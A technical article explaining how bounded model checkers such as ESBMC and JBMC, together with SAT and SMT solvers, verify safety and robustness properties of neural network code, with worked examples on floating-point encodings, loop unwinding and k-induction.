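# Verifying neural network code with SMT and SAT solvers: ESBMC, JBMC and related tools

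## Networks, safety properties, and the solvers that check them

Neural network verification uses automated reasoning to prove that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement for every input in some range, or to find an input for which it fails. Testing alone is rarely enough, because the range usually holds far too many inputs to try. ESBMC and JBMC come from software verification. Both are bounded model checkers, which translate a program, up to a fixed number of loop iterations, into a logical formula and pass the formula to a solver. ESBMC takes C and several other languages, and JBMC takes Java bytecode. Their developers built them to find ordinary bugs, such as failed assertions and reads past the end of an array. But a deployed neural network is also a program, so ESBMC is a candidate for checking one.

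### Networks and properties

A feed-forward neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another, built as a chain of simpler functions called layers. A typical layer first applies an affine map, which multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases. It then applies an activation function to each of the resulting numbers separately. The most common activation function in the verification literature is ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the notation of *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), layer $i$ computes $V_i = \text{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i)$, where $V_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous layer, $W_i$ holds the weights and $B_i$ the biases. Verification starts after training has fixed the weights and biases, so it treats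 them as constants.

The discussion below uses a toy network with one input $x$, two hidden nodes $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and one output $y = h_1 + h_2$. Only $h_1$ is non-zero when $x$ is positive, and only $h_2$ when $x$ is negative, so the network computes the absolute value of $x$.

A safety property of a network $f$ is a statement of the form

$$x \in D_{in} \implies f(x) \in D_{out}$$

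which is how Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write it. $D_{in}$ is the set of inputs that the requirement covers and $D_{out}$ the set of acceptable outputs; a programmer would call the two halves a pre-condition and a post-condition. A counterexample is a concrete input in $D_{in}$ whose output falls outside $D_{out}$.

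The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype of it used 45 small networks in place of a lookup table of over 2 GB. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One of the rules from Katz and colleagues covers an intruder approaching head-on. $D_{in}$ contains every situation in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, on a nearly opposite heading (at least 3.10 radians), with the aircraft itself flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. $D_{out}$ contains every output in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The rule is undemanding, since at those speeds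 the gap closes in under a second, but sampling still cannot prove that a network obeys it. Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to prove that a network with continuous inputs has no faulty behaviour.

Robustness is the property that researchers check most often. It requires a classifier to keep its answer everywhere within a set distance $\epsilon$ of some reference point $x_0$. Write $\text{class}(x)$ for the class that gets the highest score when the network receives $x$. Then the requirement is

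$$\text{class}(x) = \text{class}(x_0) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon$$

The formula does not require the answer at $x_0$ to be correct. A classifier that labels a photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and gives every nearby image the same wrong label, is still robust at that point.

### What the solver decides

A SAT solver decides whether a formula over true/false variables can be made true. Take

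$$(a \lor b) \land \lnot a$$

or in words, "a or b, and not a". It is satisfiable, with $a$ false and $b$ true. The solver has no need to try all four combinations: the second part forces $a$ to be false, which leaves $b$ as the only way to make the first part true. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe how a modern solver builds on this kind of forced step. Where nothing is forced, it guesses. When a guess ends in a contradiction, it backtracks and adds a new clause to the formula, which rules out the combination that caused the trouble.

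An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) extends this to formulas whose atoms are statements about numbers, bit-vectors, arrays or floating-point values. Let $a$ now stand for $x < 3$ and $b$ for $x < 1$. The same formula becomes

$$(x < 3 \lor x < 1) \land \lnot (x < 3)$$

and no number satisfies it. A "lazy" SMT solver finds this out in two rounds. Its SAT component ignores the meaning of the atoms and proposes $a$ false, $b$ true, as before. Its arithmetic component then looks for an $x$ that is at least 3 and also less than 1, finds none, and sends back the clause $a \lor \lnot b$: whatever is less than 1 is less than 3. With that clause added, the true/false problem has no solution either, and the answer is "unsatisfiable". An "eager" solver skips the dialogue and translates the arithmetic into true/false variables at the outset. For numbers of fixed width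 this means one variable per bit, a translation that goes by the name of bit-blasting.

Solvers look for one assignment that works, whereas a safety property is a claim about all inputs. The way round this is to give the solver the negation:

$$x \in D_{in} \;\land\; y = f(x) \;\land\; y \notin D_{out}$$

If this formula is unsatisfiable, no counterexample exists and the property holds. If it is satisfiable, the assignment that the solver returns contains a counterexample.

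For the toy network, suppose the property is that inputs between −1 and 1 give outputs of at most 1. The solver receives the definitions of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $y$ together with $-1 \le x \le 1$ and $y > 1$. Each ReLU becomes an if-then-else, so the solver works by cases. If $x \ge 0$, then $y = x$, and $y > 1$ contradicts $x \le 1$. If $x < 0$, then $y = -x$, and $y > 1$ contradicts $x \ge -1$. Both cases are contradictory, so the property holds. If the property instead required outputs of at most 0.5, the formula would be satisfiable, for instance with $x = 0.75$.

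If a mistake leaves $D_{in}$ empty, the negated formula is unsatisfiable and the property holds vacuously for every network. Manino and colleagues report this mistake in the first release of their benchmark of network code. Two files had lost the exponents from the constants that bounded their inputs, so no input met the condition. One of the two was labelled "unsafe", although a file with no admissible inputs cannot violate the property.

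### Numbers in a computer, and what "sound" means

So far $x$ has been a real number with unlimited precision. Computers approximate such numbers using a finite number of bits. A fixed-point number is an integer with an agreed number of fractional bits. With four fractional bits, the representable values are evenly spaced 1/16 apart, so the closest value to 0.8 is 13/16, or 0.8125, which is stored as the integer 13.

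A floating-point number has the form $s \cdot b^e$, with a significand $s$ of limited length, a base $b$ that is nearly always 2, and an exponent $e$. The IEEE 754 standard defines the common formats. Single precision, the default in the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, has 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the significand. The gap between neighbouring values grows with their size, and the computer rounds each result to a value the format can hold.

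One consequence is that the order of additions matters. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use the numbers $2^{24}$ and 1. From $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) upwards, single-precision values are 2 apart, so $2^{24} + 1$ has no representation and rounds back down to $2^{24}$. Therefore

$$(1 + 2^{24}) - 2^{24} = 0 \quad\text{but}\quad 1 + (2^{24} - 2^{24}) = 1$$

Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, although both sums give 1 in double precision. Every affine map in a network involves many additions, so two libraries that add the terms in different orders can produce different outputs from the same weights.

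A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe system safe. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always reaches a verdict. Usage varies a little: Katz and colleagues also require a sound procedure to be right when it reports a counterexample, and some writers call a method incomplete when it can raise false alarms. A false "safe" is the worst failure because anyone can check an alleged counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no comparably easy check on a proof that covers infinitely many inputs.

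A verifier is sound only with respect to a particular arithmetic. Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex, their SMT procedure for ReLU networks, is sound and complete over the real numbers. But they implemented it in floating point for speed, and they acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee that the program is sound. Szász and colleagues also criticize verifiers whose implementations are sound, because that soundness applies to the full-precision model of a network, which they consider the wrong target.

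### The function and the code

We therefore need to know what a verdict of "safe" applies to. One option is the network as a mathematical function. Network verifiers usually read this function from a file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that records the layers and weights independently of the training software. The property to be checked is in a separate file, often written in the VNN-LIB language. The function is comparatively easy to reason about, and Manino and colleagues say the best network verifiers can handle over a million neurons, at least when checking robustness.

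Reading the ONNX file as a real-valued function leaves out the rounding, the order of the additions, the memory accesses and the particular implementation of functions such as the exponential. ONNX also still lacks a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what its operations compute, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026). Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the difference between the verified network and the running one the implementation gap. They write that people convert networks to ONNX largely by hand, without verifying the result, and that there is no translation from the file back to the original. A proof about the real-valued function may therefore not hold for the floating-point program, and a counterexample to the function may be harmless when the program runs.

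The other candidate is the code. A software verifier such as ESBMC reads C source in which the number types, the order of operations and the arrays are all explicit, so it can check the effects of rounding as well as memory errors unrelated to the network's mathematics. It still relies on assumptions about how memory works and what external library functions return. Manino and colleagues point out that the C99 standard leaves the accuracy of even basic floating-point arithmetic, and of the mathematical library, to each implementation. IEEE 754 is stricter about addition and multiplication, but it only recommends that languages provide functions such as the exponential. A proof about a network with a tanh or sigmoid activation therefore depends on which implementation of those functions the verifier modelled.

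Manino and colleagues generated much of their C code with onnx2c and keras2c, which convert a high-level description of a network into plain C for microcontrollers. On a microcontroller, the generated C may well be the code that is deployed. But if the network runs through PyTorch on a graphics processor, a proof about the C code covers a different program from the one deployed, although both use the same weights.

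### Early attempts

Solvers were first used to check neural networks in 2010, when Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, attempted what they believed to be the first formal verification of its kind. Their network was a multi-layer perceptron, an older name for a fully connected feed-forward network, with three hidden neurons. It predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from six joint angles. They had trained it on positions within 0.35 m of the centre and wanted to prove that its predictions never left that range.

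The hidden neurons used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve whose exponential cannot be expressed in the linear arithmetic Pulina and Tacchella relied on. They therefore covered the curve with boxes. Its slope never exceeds 1/4, so over an interval of length $p$ it rises by at most $p/4$, and boxes of that height are sure to contain it. They then gave the solver HySAT the boxed network and the negated property. If HySAT returned "unsatisfiable", the real network was safe too. If it found a violation, they ran the real network at the midpoint of the offending region. When the violation proved spurious, they shrank the boxes and tried again.

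They proved a bound of ±0.575 m and found genuine violations at ±0.55 m. The network had looked excellent by ordinary measures, with an estimated error of 0.024 m, but the search found an input where it predicted 0.484 m and the simulator gave 0.17 m. Retraining on such inputs in an automatic loop tightened the provable bound to ±0.45 m. Greater precision took much longer to check. For one easy property, making the boxes ten times smaller raised HySAT's running time from 0.13 seconds to 30 seconds, and another factor of ten raised it to about 27 hours. *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), on the blog decomposition.al, objects that anyone who needs outputs within a range can clamp them to it. The objection is fair for this property, but clamping does not help with robustness, where the acceptable output depends on the input.

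Scheibler and colleagues came closer to what ESBMC does. They studied a neural network that balances a pole on a cart by choosing the force that moves the cart along a rail at each step. They applied bounded model checking to the controller and the physics together, using iSAT3, an SMT solver that narrows intervals of possible values and can handle exponentials and cosines. They took the physics from a C++ program that split each 20-millisecond step into ten iterations. Because iSAT3 doesn't support loops, they wrote out all ten iterations, and a single step required more than 400 constraints.

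Using this direct translation, with a limit of 900 seconds and 8 GB of memory, iSAT3 could check a simple property, about which states the system can reach from a given range, for only three steps, or 60 milliseconds of balancing. It managed two steps for a harder property that involved reasoning backwards from outputs to inputs. Scheibler and colleagues then added special functions to the solver that computed the network's output and the cart's next state without exposing the intermediate values to the search. For the simple property at three steps, this reduced the number of solver variables from 187,804 to 361. The solver could now check the simple property at 500 steps in 75 seconds, and the harder one at 10 steps, the largest depth they tried for it, in under two seconds.

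Ten steps is a fifth of a second. Scheibler and colleagues wrote that safety verification remained unsolved, since they could handle only rather small depths and very basic properties. The 500-step run also needed numbers with a 1,024-bit significand, because the intervals widen with each operation until ordinary double precision is too coarse to be useful. The physics was originally written in C++, but the formula used real-valued variables, so it did not model the original program's rounding. Scheibler and colleagues also translated the code into constraints themselves, for one program, whereas ESBMC generates the formula automatically from the source and keeps the program's own number types.

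## How ESBMC turns a program into a formula

ESBMC generates a formula of the form $C \land \lnot P$. The constraints $C$ describe what the program computes, and the properties $P$ are the conditions that should hold while it runs.

### From CBMC to ESBMC

Much of ESBMC's method comes from CBMC, a bounded model checker for C that uses a SAT solver. ESBMC started in 2008 as a fork of CBMC, according to *An Efficient Floating-Point Bit-Blasting API for Verifying C Programs* (Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole, 2020). The first publication, *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (Cordeiro, Fischer and Marques-Silva, 2009), presented the tool as ESW-CBMC. It kept CBMC's front end unchanged and replaced the last stage, so that the formula went to an SMT solver (CVC3, Boolector or Z3) instead of a SAT solver. By November 2009 the tool had its present name, which appears in *Continuous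 Verification of Large Embedded Software using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking* (2009).

The reason for the change was that translating a program into true/false variables loses structure. CBMC turned every addition into a circuit over single bits before the solver started, and its formulas grew with the size of the program's arrays. An SMT solver receives the addition as one term, which it can simplify or cancel before expanding anything. In tests on embedded software, CBMC ran out of memory on a Fourier transform and a signal filter that ESW-CBMC could check. It also hit the one-hour limit on a matrix decomposition that took ESW-CBMC under two seconds. But ESW-CBMC treated `float` and `double` as fixed-point numbers at the time, so we can learn little about floating-point code from these results.

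The most detailed account of the tool since then is a survey, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*. Cordeiro is ESBMC's founding developer and co-founded VeriBee, a company that grew out of it. The survey discloses this, and that 26 of its 107 sources come from the ESBMC team. It is a good source on how the tool is built, but these ties make it a weaker one on how well the tool performs.

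Dantas and colleagues report that ESBMC 5.0, in 2018, re-engineered almost every component inherited from CBMC. ESBMC now supports six SMT solvers: Z3, Bitwuzla, Boolector, MathSAT, cvc5 and Yices 2. It uses heuristics to choose a solver unless the user names one.

### A neuron and its harness

The rest of this discussion follows a single neuron through the pipeline:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(0.3\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2 - 0.55)$$

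The property is that $y$ is greater than 0 whenever both inputs lie between 0.95 and 1. This holds over the real numbers. Both weights are positive, so the smallest output is $0.285 + 0.285 - 0.55 = 0.02$, at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.95$.

In C, the neuron and its property could look like this:

```c
const float w[2] = {0.3f, 0.3f};

float neuron(float x[2]) {
    float s = 0.0f;
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++)
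        s = s + w[i] * x[i];
    s = s - 0.55f;
    if (s > 0.0f) return s;
    else return 0.0f;
}

int main(void) {
    float x[2];
    x[0] = nondet_float();
    x[1] = nondet_float();
    assume(x[0] >= 0.95f && x[0] <= 1.0f);
    assume(x[1] >= 0.95f && x[1] <= 1.0f);
    float y = neuron(x);
    assert(y > 0.0f);
    return 0;
}
```

The `main` function is a harness that exists only for the verifier. `nondet_float()` stands for an arbitrary `float`, `assume` discards every execution that fails its condition, and `assert` states what must hold in the executions that remain. So the two `assume` lines are $D_{in}$ and the `assert` line is $D_{out}$. Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020) use the same three constructs in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* to check a function that rescales pixels, assuming that each pixel lies between 0 and 255 and asserting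 that each result lies between 0 and 1.

An arbitrary `float` might also be an infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0). The `assume` lines exclude both, because infinities are outside the range and any comparison such as `>=` is false if one side is NaN.

### From C to equations

**The GOTO program.** The front end parses the source, works out the types, and translates the program into a simpler language in which all control flow consists of jumps. For the neuron, the result is roughly:

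```
    s = 0
    i = 0
1:  IF !(i < 2) GOTO 2
    s = s + w[i] * x[i]
    i = i + 1
    GOTO 1
2:  s = s - 0.55
    IF !(s > 0) GOTO 3
    y = s
    GOTO 4
3:  y = 0
4:  ASSERT y > 0
```

Every language that ESBMC supports goes through this form, so a new language needs a new front end but no new solver code.

**Unwinding.** A formula can't contain a loop, so ESBMC replaces the loop with copies of its body. With a bound of $k = 2$:

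```c
if (i < 2) {
    s = s + w[i] * x[i];  i = i + 1;
    if (i < 2) {
        s = s + w[i] * x[i];  i = i + 1;
        assert(!(i < 2));   /* unwinding assertion */
    }
}
```

The last line is an unwinding assertion. It fails if the loop could run a third time, which would mean that two copies were too few.

**Single assignment.** The variable `s` changes several times, whereas a variable in a formula has one value. ESBMC therefore gives each assignment a fresh name, a format known as static single assignment (SSA). Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two arbitrary inputs. After unwinding, the program is a list of equations:

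$$
\begin{aligned}
& 0.95 \le r_1 \le 1, \quad 0.95 \le r_2 \le 1 \\
& s_1 = 0 \\
& s_2 = s_1 + 0.3\, r_1 \\
& s_3 = s_2 + 0.3\, r_2 \\
& s_4 = s_3 - 0.55 \\
& y_1 = s_4, \quad y_2 = 0 \\
& y_3 = \text{ite}(s_4 > 0,\; y_1,\; y_2)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each branch of the ReLU assigns a value to `y`. Where the branches rejoin, an "ite" (if-then-else) expression selects $y_1$ if the condition held and $y_2$ otherwise.

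The list leaves out the arrays, which the solver handles through two functions. The term $\text{store}(a, i, v)$ is the array $a$ with the value $v$ at position $i$, and $\text{select}(a, i)$ is the value at position $i$. Two axioms connect them:

$$
\text{select}(\text{store}(a,i,v),\,j) =
\begin{cases}
v & \text{if } i = j \\
\text{select}(a,j) & \text{if } i \ne j
\end{cases}
$$

Here the program writes $r_1$ to position 0 and $r_2$ to position 1, so the axioms reduce `x[0]` to $r_1$ and `x[1]` to $r_2$.

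**The negated property.** $C$ is the conjunction of the equations above, and $P$ is $y_3 > 0$. The solver receives

$$C \;\land\; \lnot(y_3 > 0)$$

and can reason by cases. If $s_4 > 0$, then $y_3 = s_4$, which contradicts $\lnot(y_3 > 0)$. If $s_4 \le 0$, then $y_3 = 0$, which is what the negated property asks for. But $s_4 \le 0$ requires $0.3\,r_1 + 0.3\,r_2 \le 0.55$, and the lower bounds on the inputs make that sum at least 0.57. Neither case is possible, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the property holds over the reals.

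Besides the user's assertion, $P$ usually contains conditions that the front end adds for array bounds, arithmetic overflow and null pointers, as Cordeiro and colleagues describe. In the neuron, every read of `w[i]` and `x[i]` comes with the conditions $0 \le i$ and $i < 2$. If the programmer had written `i <= 2` in the loop, a third copy of the body would read `w[2]`, which doesn't exist, and ESBMC would report the out-of-bounds read.

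If the assertion were `y > 0.03f`, the formula would be satisfiable, for instance with $r_1 = r_2 = 0.95$. ESBMC would then translate the solver's assignment into a trace, which lists the program steps with the value of each variable. In this trace, the sum reaches 0.285, then 0.57, then falls to 0.02, and the assertion fails. ESBMC can also write the trace in the format that the annual software verification competition, SV-COMP, uses for independent checking. Dantas and colleagues note that ESBMC also produces a witness for a successful proof, but that validators for such witnesses have known limitations.

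### When a bounded check is a full proof

Bounded model checking is normally used to find bugs. If the solver finds no violation within $k$ iterations, there might still be one at iteration $k+1$. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a bounded check becomes a proof once $k$ reaches the completeness threshold, the largest number of iterations any loop in the program can perform. They acknowledge that for complex software, one can often guarantee a property only up to some bound.

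Loops are unusually easy to bound in code that runs a trained feed-forward network. The loops in a dot product, a matrix multiplication or a convolution run over the dimensions of a layer, which are constant by the time training ends. The neuron's loop, for example, never runs more than twice, whatever the input. ESBMC can therefore unwind such code completely, so if it finds no counterexample up to the bound, none exists. The unwinding assertions confirm that the bound was large enough.

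Complete unwinding can still produce a large formula. A fully connected layer with 50 inputs and 50 outputs adds 2,500 multiplications to it. For networks, the bound rarely prevents a proof in principle, but time and memory limit what can be proved in practice.

If the user doesn't know the right bound, incremental BMC can search for it. Sena and colleagues describe ESBMC as trying increasing values of $k$, with two steps at each value. First, it replaces each unwinding assertion with an assumption that the loop has finished and looks for a property violation. If it finds none, it checks whether the loops really have finished.

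For the neuron, the search goes as follows:

- With $k = 1$, the variable `i` equals 1 after the only copy of the body. The assumption $\lnot(i < 2)$ is false, so no execution gets as far as `assert(y > 0.0f)` and the first step finds no violation. The second step then finds that the loop could continue.
- With $k = 2$, `i` equals 2 and the assumption is true. The first step checks the real property and finds no violation. The second step confirms that the loop has finished, and ESBMC reports success.

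The result of the first step at $k = 1$ is vacuous, like a property with an empty $D_{in}$. Reporting "safe" after this step alone would be unsound, and the second step prevents that.

"Incremental" can also mean that the solver reuses its work from one bound to the next. A solver with an incremental interface can keep its results from bound $k$ and add only the new equations for $k+1$. Dantas and colleagues say that the option `--incremental-bmc` does this, and report speed-ups of more than three times on programs that need deep unwinding. They also warn that memory use can become prohibitive beyond a depth of about 500. But in 2020 Gadelha and colleagues ran the option with five solvers, while noting that ESBMC supported incremental solving only for Z3. At that time, then, the option guaranteed only the repeated search, and reuse depended on the solver.

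### Programs that never stop

A network is often part of a controller that reads sensors, computes an output and repeats until someone switches it off. The loops inside the network have constant bounds, but the controller's outer loop is unbounded. Its unwinding assertion fails for every $k$, so incremental BMC can find bugs in such a program but never prove it safe.

k-induction can. It extends ordinary mathematical induction and has two parts:

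1. The base case checks that no violation occurs in the first $k$ steps from the program's real starting state.
2. The inductive step starts from an arbitrary state. It assumes that the property holds for $k$ consecutive states and checks that it must also hold in the next one.

If both formulas are unsatisfiable (each contains a negated property, as before), then the property holds for executions of any length.

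As an example, take a controller that applies each of the neuron's outputs one step late:

```c
float u = 0.02f, next = 0.02f;
while (1) {
    /* read x[0] and x[1], with the same assume lines */
    u = next;
    next = neuron(x);
    assert(u > 0.0f);
}
```

With $k = 1$ the inductive step fails. The solver can start from any state in which $u$ is positive, including one where `next` is −1. After one pass from that state, $u$ is −1 and the assertion fails. No real execution reaches that state, since `next` always holds either 0.02 or an output of the neuron, but the induction hypothesis doesn't exclude it.

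With $k = 2$ the inductive step succeeds. The hypothesis covers two consecutive states separated by one full pass through the loop. During that pass the neuron computes `next` from inputs within the allowed range, so `next` and the following value of $u$ are both positive. The base case also holds, so the property is true for every iteration of the loop.

Raising $k$ doesn't always help. Suppose the controller also multiplies $u$ by a variable `gain` whenever an operator presses a button. `gain` starts at 1, and the loop resets it to 1 if it is ever larger, so it is always 1 when the program runs. But for every $k$, the solver can start from a state where `gain` is −1 and choose inputs where the button is pressed only after $k$ steps.

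The usual remedy is to strengthen the hypothesis with an invariant, a fact that is true in every reachable state. Here "`gain` equals 1" is enough. ESBMC uses static analysis to compute a range for each variable at each point of the program, and adds the ranges as assumptions. Dantas and colleagues attribute up to 7% more proofs under k-induction to this analysis. They also describe a method in which a large language model generates candidate invariants. ESBMC checks each candidate with the solver before using it, so a bad one wastes time but can't make the proof wrong.

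### Two ways to encode floating-point numbers

The equations for the neuron used real numbers, but the program uses `float`. The choice matters for integers too. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example

$$a > 0 \land b > 0 \implies a + b > 0$$

which is true of mathematical integers and false of fixed-width ones, because the sum can overflow and become negative. They found that most of their formulas were faster to solve with unbounded numbers, and left the choice between speed and accuracy to the user.

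ESBMC's early fixed-point encoding of `float` had a similar weakness. Gadelha and colleagues illustrate it with a program that adds 0.1 and 0.2 in double precision and asserts that the result equals 0.3. The assertion fails on a real computer because none of the three numbers has an exact binary representation and the rounding errors don't cancel. With the fixed-point encoding, ESBMC wrongly found that the assertion held.

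There are now two more accurate encodings.

**In the first encoding, ESBMC translates floating-point arithmetic instead of leaving it to the solver.** It represents each `float` as a vector of 32 bits and each floating-point operation as integer operations on such vectors. The solver only needs to support bit-vectors, which it then reduces to single bits. Gadelha and colleagues wrote this translation so that Boolector and Yices, which had no floating-point support, could check programs that use `float`.

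Every operation goes through four stages, which follow the design of floating-point hardware. Take the neuron's first multiplication, `w[0] * x[0]`, with `x[0]` equal to `0.95f`:

1. *Unpack.* The translation splits each number into a sign, an exponent and a significand, and restores the leading 1 that the storage format omits. The constant `0.3f` is $10{,}066{,}330 \times 2^{-25}$ and `0.95f` is $15{,}938{,}355 \times 2^{-24}$.
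2. *Operate.* It multiplies the significands and adds the exponents, which gives $160{,}440{,}741{,}087{,}150 \times 2^{-49}$. This product is exact, but it is 48 bits long and the format has room for 24.
3. *Round.* Dropping the last 24 bits leaves 9,563,013 and a remainder of about 0.38. That is less than half, so the result rounds down to $9{,}563{,}013 \times 2^{-25}$, slightly below 0.285.
4. *Pack.* The three parts become a single 32-bit vector again.

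The bits of `x[0]` are unknown in the formula, so each stage is a circuit that has to work for every possible input. The weights are constants, which simplifies the multiplication. The significand of `0.3f` contains twelve 1s, so multiplying by it amounts to adding twelve shifted copies of the other significand. If both factors were unknown, the circuit would have to allow for 24 copies.

Special values add further cases. In *Building Better Bit-Blasting for Floating-Point Problems*, Brain, Schanda and Sun (2019) count 125 cases for a single addition, since each of the two operands can fall into five classes of number and there are five rounding modes. They wrote SymFPU, a library of floating-point circuits for use inside solvers. One of its optimizations keeps intermediate results unpacked, which suits dot products well because a chain of operations doesn't have to pack and unpack at every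 step.

We can work out by hand what the solver should conclude about the neuron. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so raising an input can't lower the output, and the minimum is still at 0.95 for both inputs. If every operation rounds to single precision, the output there is about 0.01999998. The property survives, since the rounding errors are around a million times smaller than the margin of 0.02. (Fixed-point arithmetic with only a few fractional bits can use up that margin.)

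The second encoding uses the SMT theory of floating-point numbers, part of the SMT-LIB standard that most solvers follow. ESBMC writes a floating-point addition as one term with a stated rounding mode, and the solver translates the arithmetic.

Dantas and colleagues strongly prefer the second encoding. They write that bit-blasting produces prohibitively large formulas, with thousands of clauses for one double-precision addition, whereas solvers such as Bitwuzla and MathSAT treat floating-point operations as "first-class theory atoms". They say this encoding "reliably outperforms bit-blasting". Their description implies that the second encoding avoids bit-blasting.

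Most solvers still translate floating-point operations into bit-vector operations. Bitwuzla uses SymFPU to do this, and its main method for bit-vectors is then to translate them into a SAT problem, according to its system description (Niemetz and Preiner, 2023). These are the same two translations, except that the solver does the first one instead of ESBMC. cvc5 also uses SymFPU. Z3 also bit-blasts, and Gadelha and colleagues based much of their own translation on Z3's.

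Bitwuzla doesn't always expand everything. *Bit-Precise Interpolation in Bitwuzla* (Niemetz and Preiner, 2026) describes a procedure that first replaces computationally demanding arithmetic on wide bit-vectors with unconstrained placeholders, then adds detail only as the search requires it. MathSAT offers both bit-blasting and a solver that narrows intervals of possible values while learning from conflicts, according to *An efficient constraint based framework for handling floating point SMT problems* (2020). Brain and colleagues say that interval methods do well on "large but easy" problems and do poorly when the variables depend on each other in complicated ways.

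The claim about performance can be tested against an experiment that Cordeiro himself co-authored. Gadelha and colleagues ran ESBMC on 466 floating-point programs from SV-COMP 2020, with limits of 15 minutes and 15 GB for each. The numbers of correct verdicts were:

| Solver | Solver's own floating-point theory | ESBMC's translation to bit-vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Boolector (with the SAT solver Lingeling) | not supported | 421 |
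| MathSAT | 414 | 329 |
| Z3 | 390 | 387 |

The claim is true of MathSAT, which solved 85 more programs with its own floating-point theory than with bit-blasting, but "reliably" is too strong a word for the results as a whole. Gadelha and colleagues suspect MathSAT's interval-based algorithm is the reason for its gain, but they couldn't confirm this because MathSAT is closed source. The choice made almost no difference for Z3, as one would expect if Z3 does much the same translation internally, though its own formulas were 1–2% smaller. Boolector, which had no floating-point theory, achieved the best overall result with bit-blasting. The ranking may be out of date, since solvers have changed since 2020 and Bitwuzla has succeeded Boolector.

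In the same experiment, CBMC, which relies mainly on SAT solvers, gave 420 correct verdicts and ESBMC gave 421. So the move to SMT, which helped so much in 2009, brought no visible advantage on these floating-point programs. My guess is that both tools ultimately pass similar circuits to a SAT solver, though the experiment doesn't show the cause.

Formula size is still a problem with bit-blasting. Preiner (2024) lists floating-point arithmetic among the applications where it is severe, because arithmetic circuits grow quickly with the number of bits. A neural network consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and choosing the second encoding doesn't remove them.

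### Models of exp and tanh

The neuron needs only multiplication, addition and a comparison. If it used tanh instead of ReLU, the code would call `tanhf` from C's `math.h` library, and the encodings above would not be enough. The SMT theory of floating-point numbers includes division and square root, but not the exponential or tanh. The source code of `tanhf` is usually not part of the program either. Without further information, a verifier would have to assume that `tanhf` could return any number, and would report that $y$ might be negative.

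ESBMC analyses an operational model, which is a C implementation of the function, in place of the library's version. The call to `tanhf` becomes ordinary code with branches and arithmetic, which ESBMC unwinds and renames like the rest of the program. Some of ESBMC's models for `math.h` come from MUSL, a small and readable implementation of the C standard library.

Dantas and colleagues describe the models as faithful to the behaviour of each library routine, but libraries differ in accuracy. According to its documentation, MUSL rounds the square root `sqrtf` correctly and has only "small" errors in the other functions. Manino and colleagues also consider CORE-MATH, a library whose functions always round correctly and use formally verified algorithms. But it has no square root function, and its sine and cosine use 128-bit arithmetic that most software verifiers don't support.

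If a proof uses MUSL's `tanhf` and the deployed program links to another library, the last few bits of the result may differ. That hardly matters for a property with a margin of 0.02, since tanh(0.02) is about 0.019997, but it can matter for a property with no margin. Models also make the formula larger. When Manino and colleagues supplied explicit implementations to eight verifiers, the results did not visibly improve.

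The same technique works for larger libraries. Networks on graphics processors often rely on NVIDIA's cuBLAS and cuDNN for matrix multiplication and other layer operations, and ESBMC can't analyse the compiled libraries. Sena and colleagues wrote models of the functions they needed and tested them on fixed inputs. The assumption that the models match the real functions is bigger here, because a library optimized for parallel hardware may add the terms of a matrix product in a different order.

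## Java and Python code through JBMC, ESBMC-Jimple and ESBMC-Python

People usually train neural networks in Python, and some of those networks then run inside Java applications. Both languages leave more work to the runtime system than C does, including managing memory and choosing which method a call runs. A verifier must make these steps explicit before it can build a formula. JBMC does this for Java, ESBMC-Jimple for Kotlin and other languages that run on the Java virtual machine (JVM), and ESBMC-Python for Python.

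### How JBMC handles Java

JBMC is the Java counterpart of CBMC. Its developers started work on it in 2015, according to *A Bounded Model Checking Tool for Java Bytecode* (Brenguier, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2023). They added a Java front end and a model of the Java library to CPROVER, the framework behind CBMC. JBMC uses the same bounded model checking engine as CBMC and passes its formulas to MiniSAT, a SAT solver, according to *JBMC* (2019), which describes its entry in the 2019 software verification competition.

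JBMC reads bytecode, the instructions that the Java compiler produces for the JVM, and translates it into a GOTO program. Unwinding and single assignment then work as they do for C. The harder part is translating the Java features that GOTO programs lack.

JBMC has to handle Java's virtual calls, in which the object's type at run time determines which method runs. Suppose a network keeps its layers in an array of type `Layer`, and the classes `Dense` and `Relu` each define their own `forward` method. JBMC replaces the call `layer.forward(x)` with a switch over the type of the object that `layer` refers to, running `Dense.forward` for a `Dense` and `Relu.forward` for a `Relu`.

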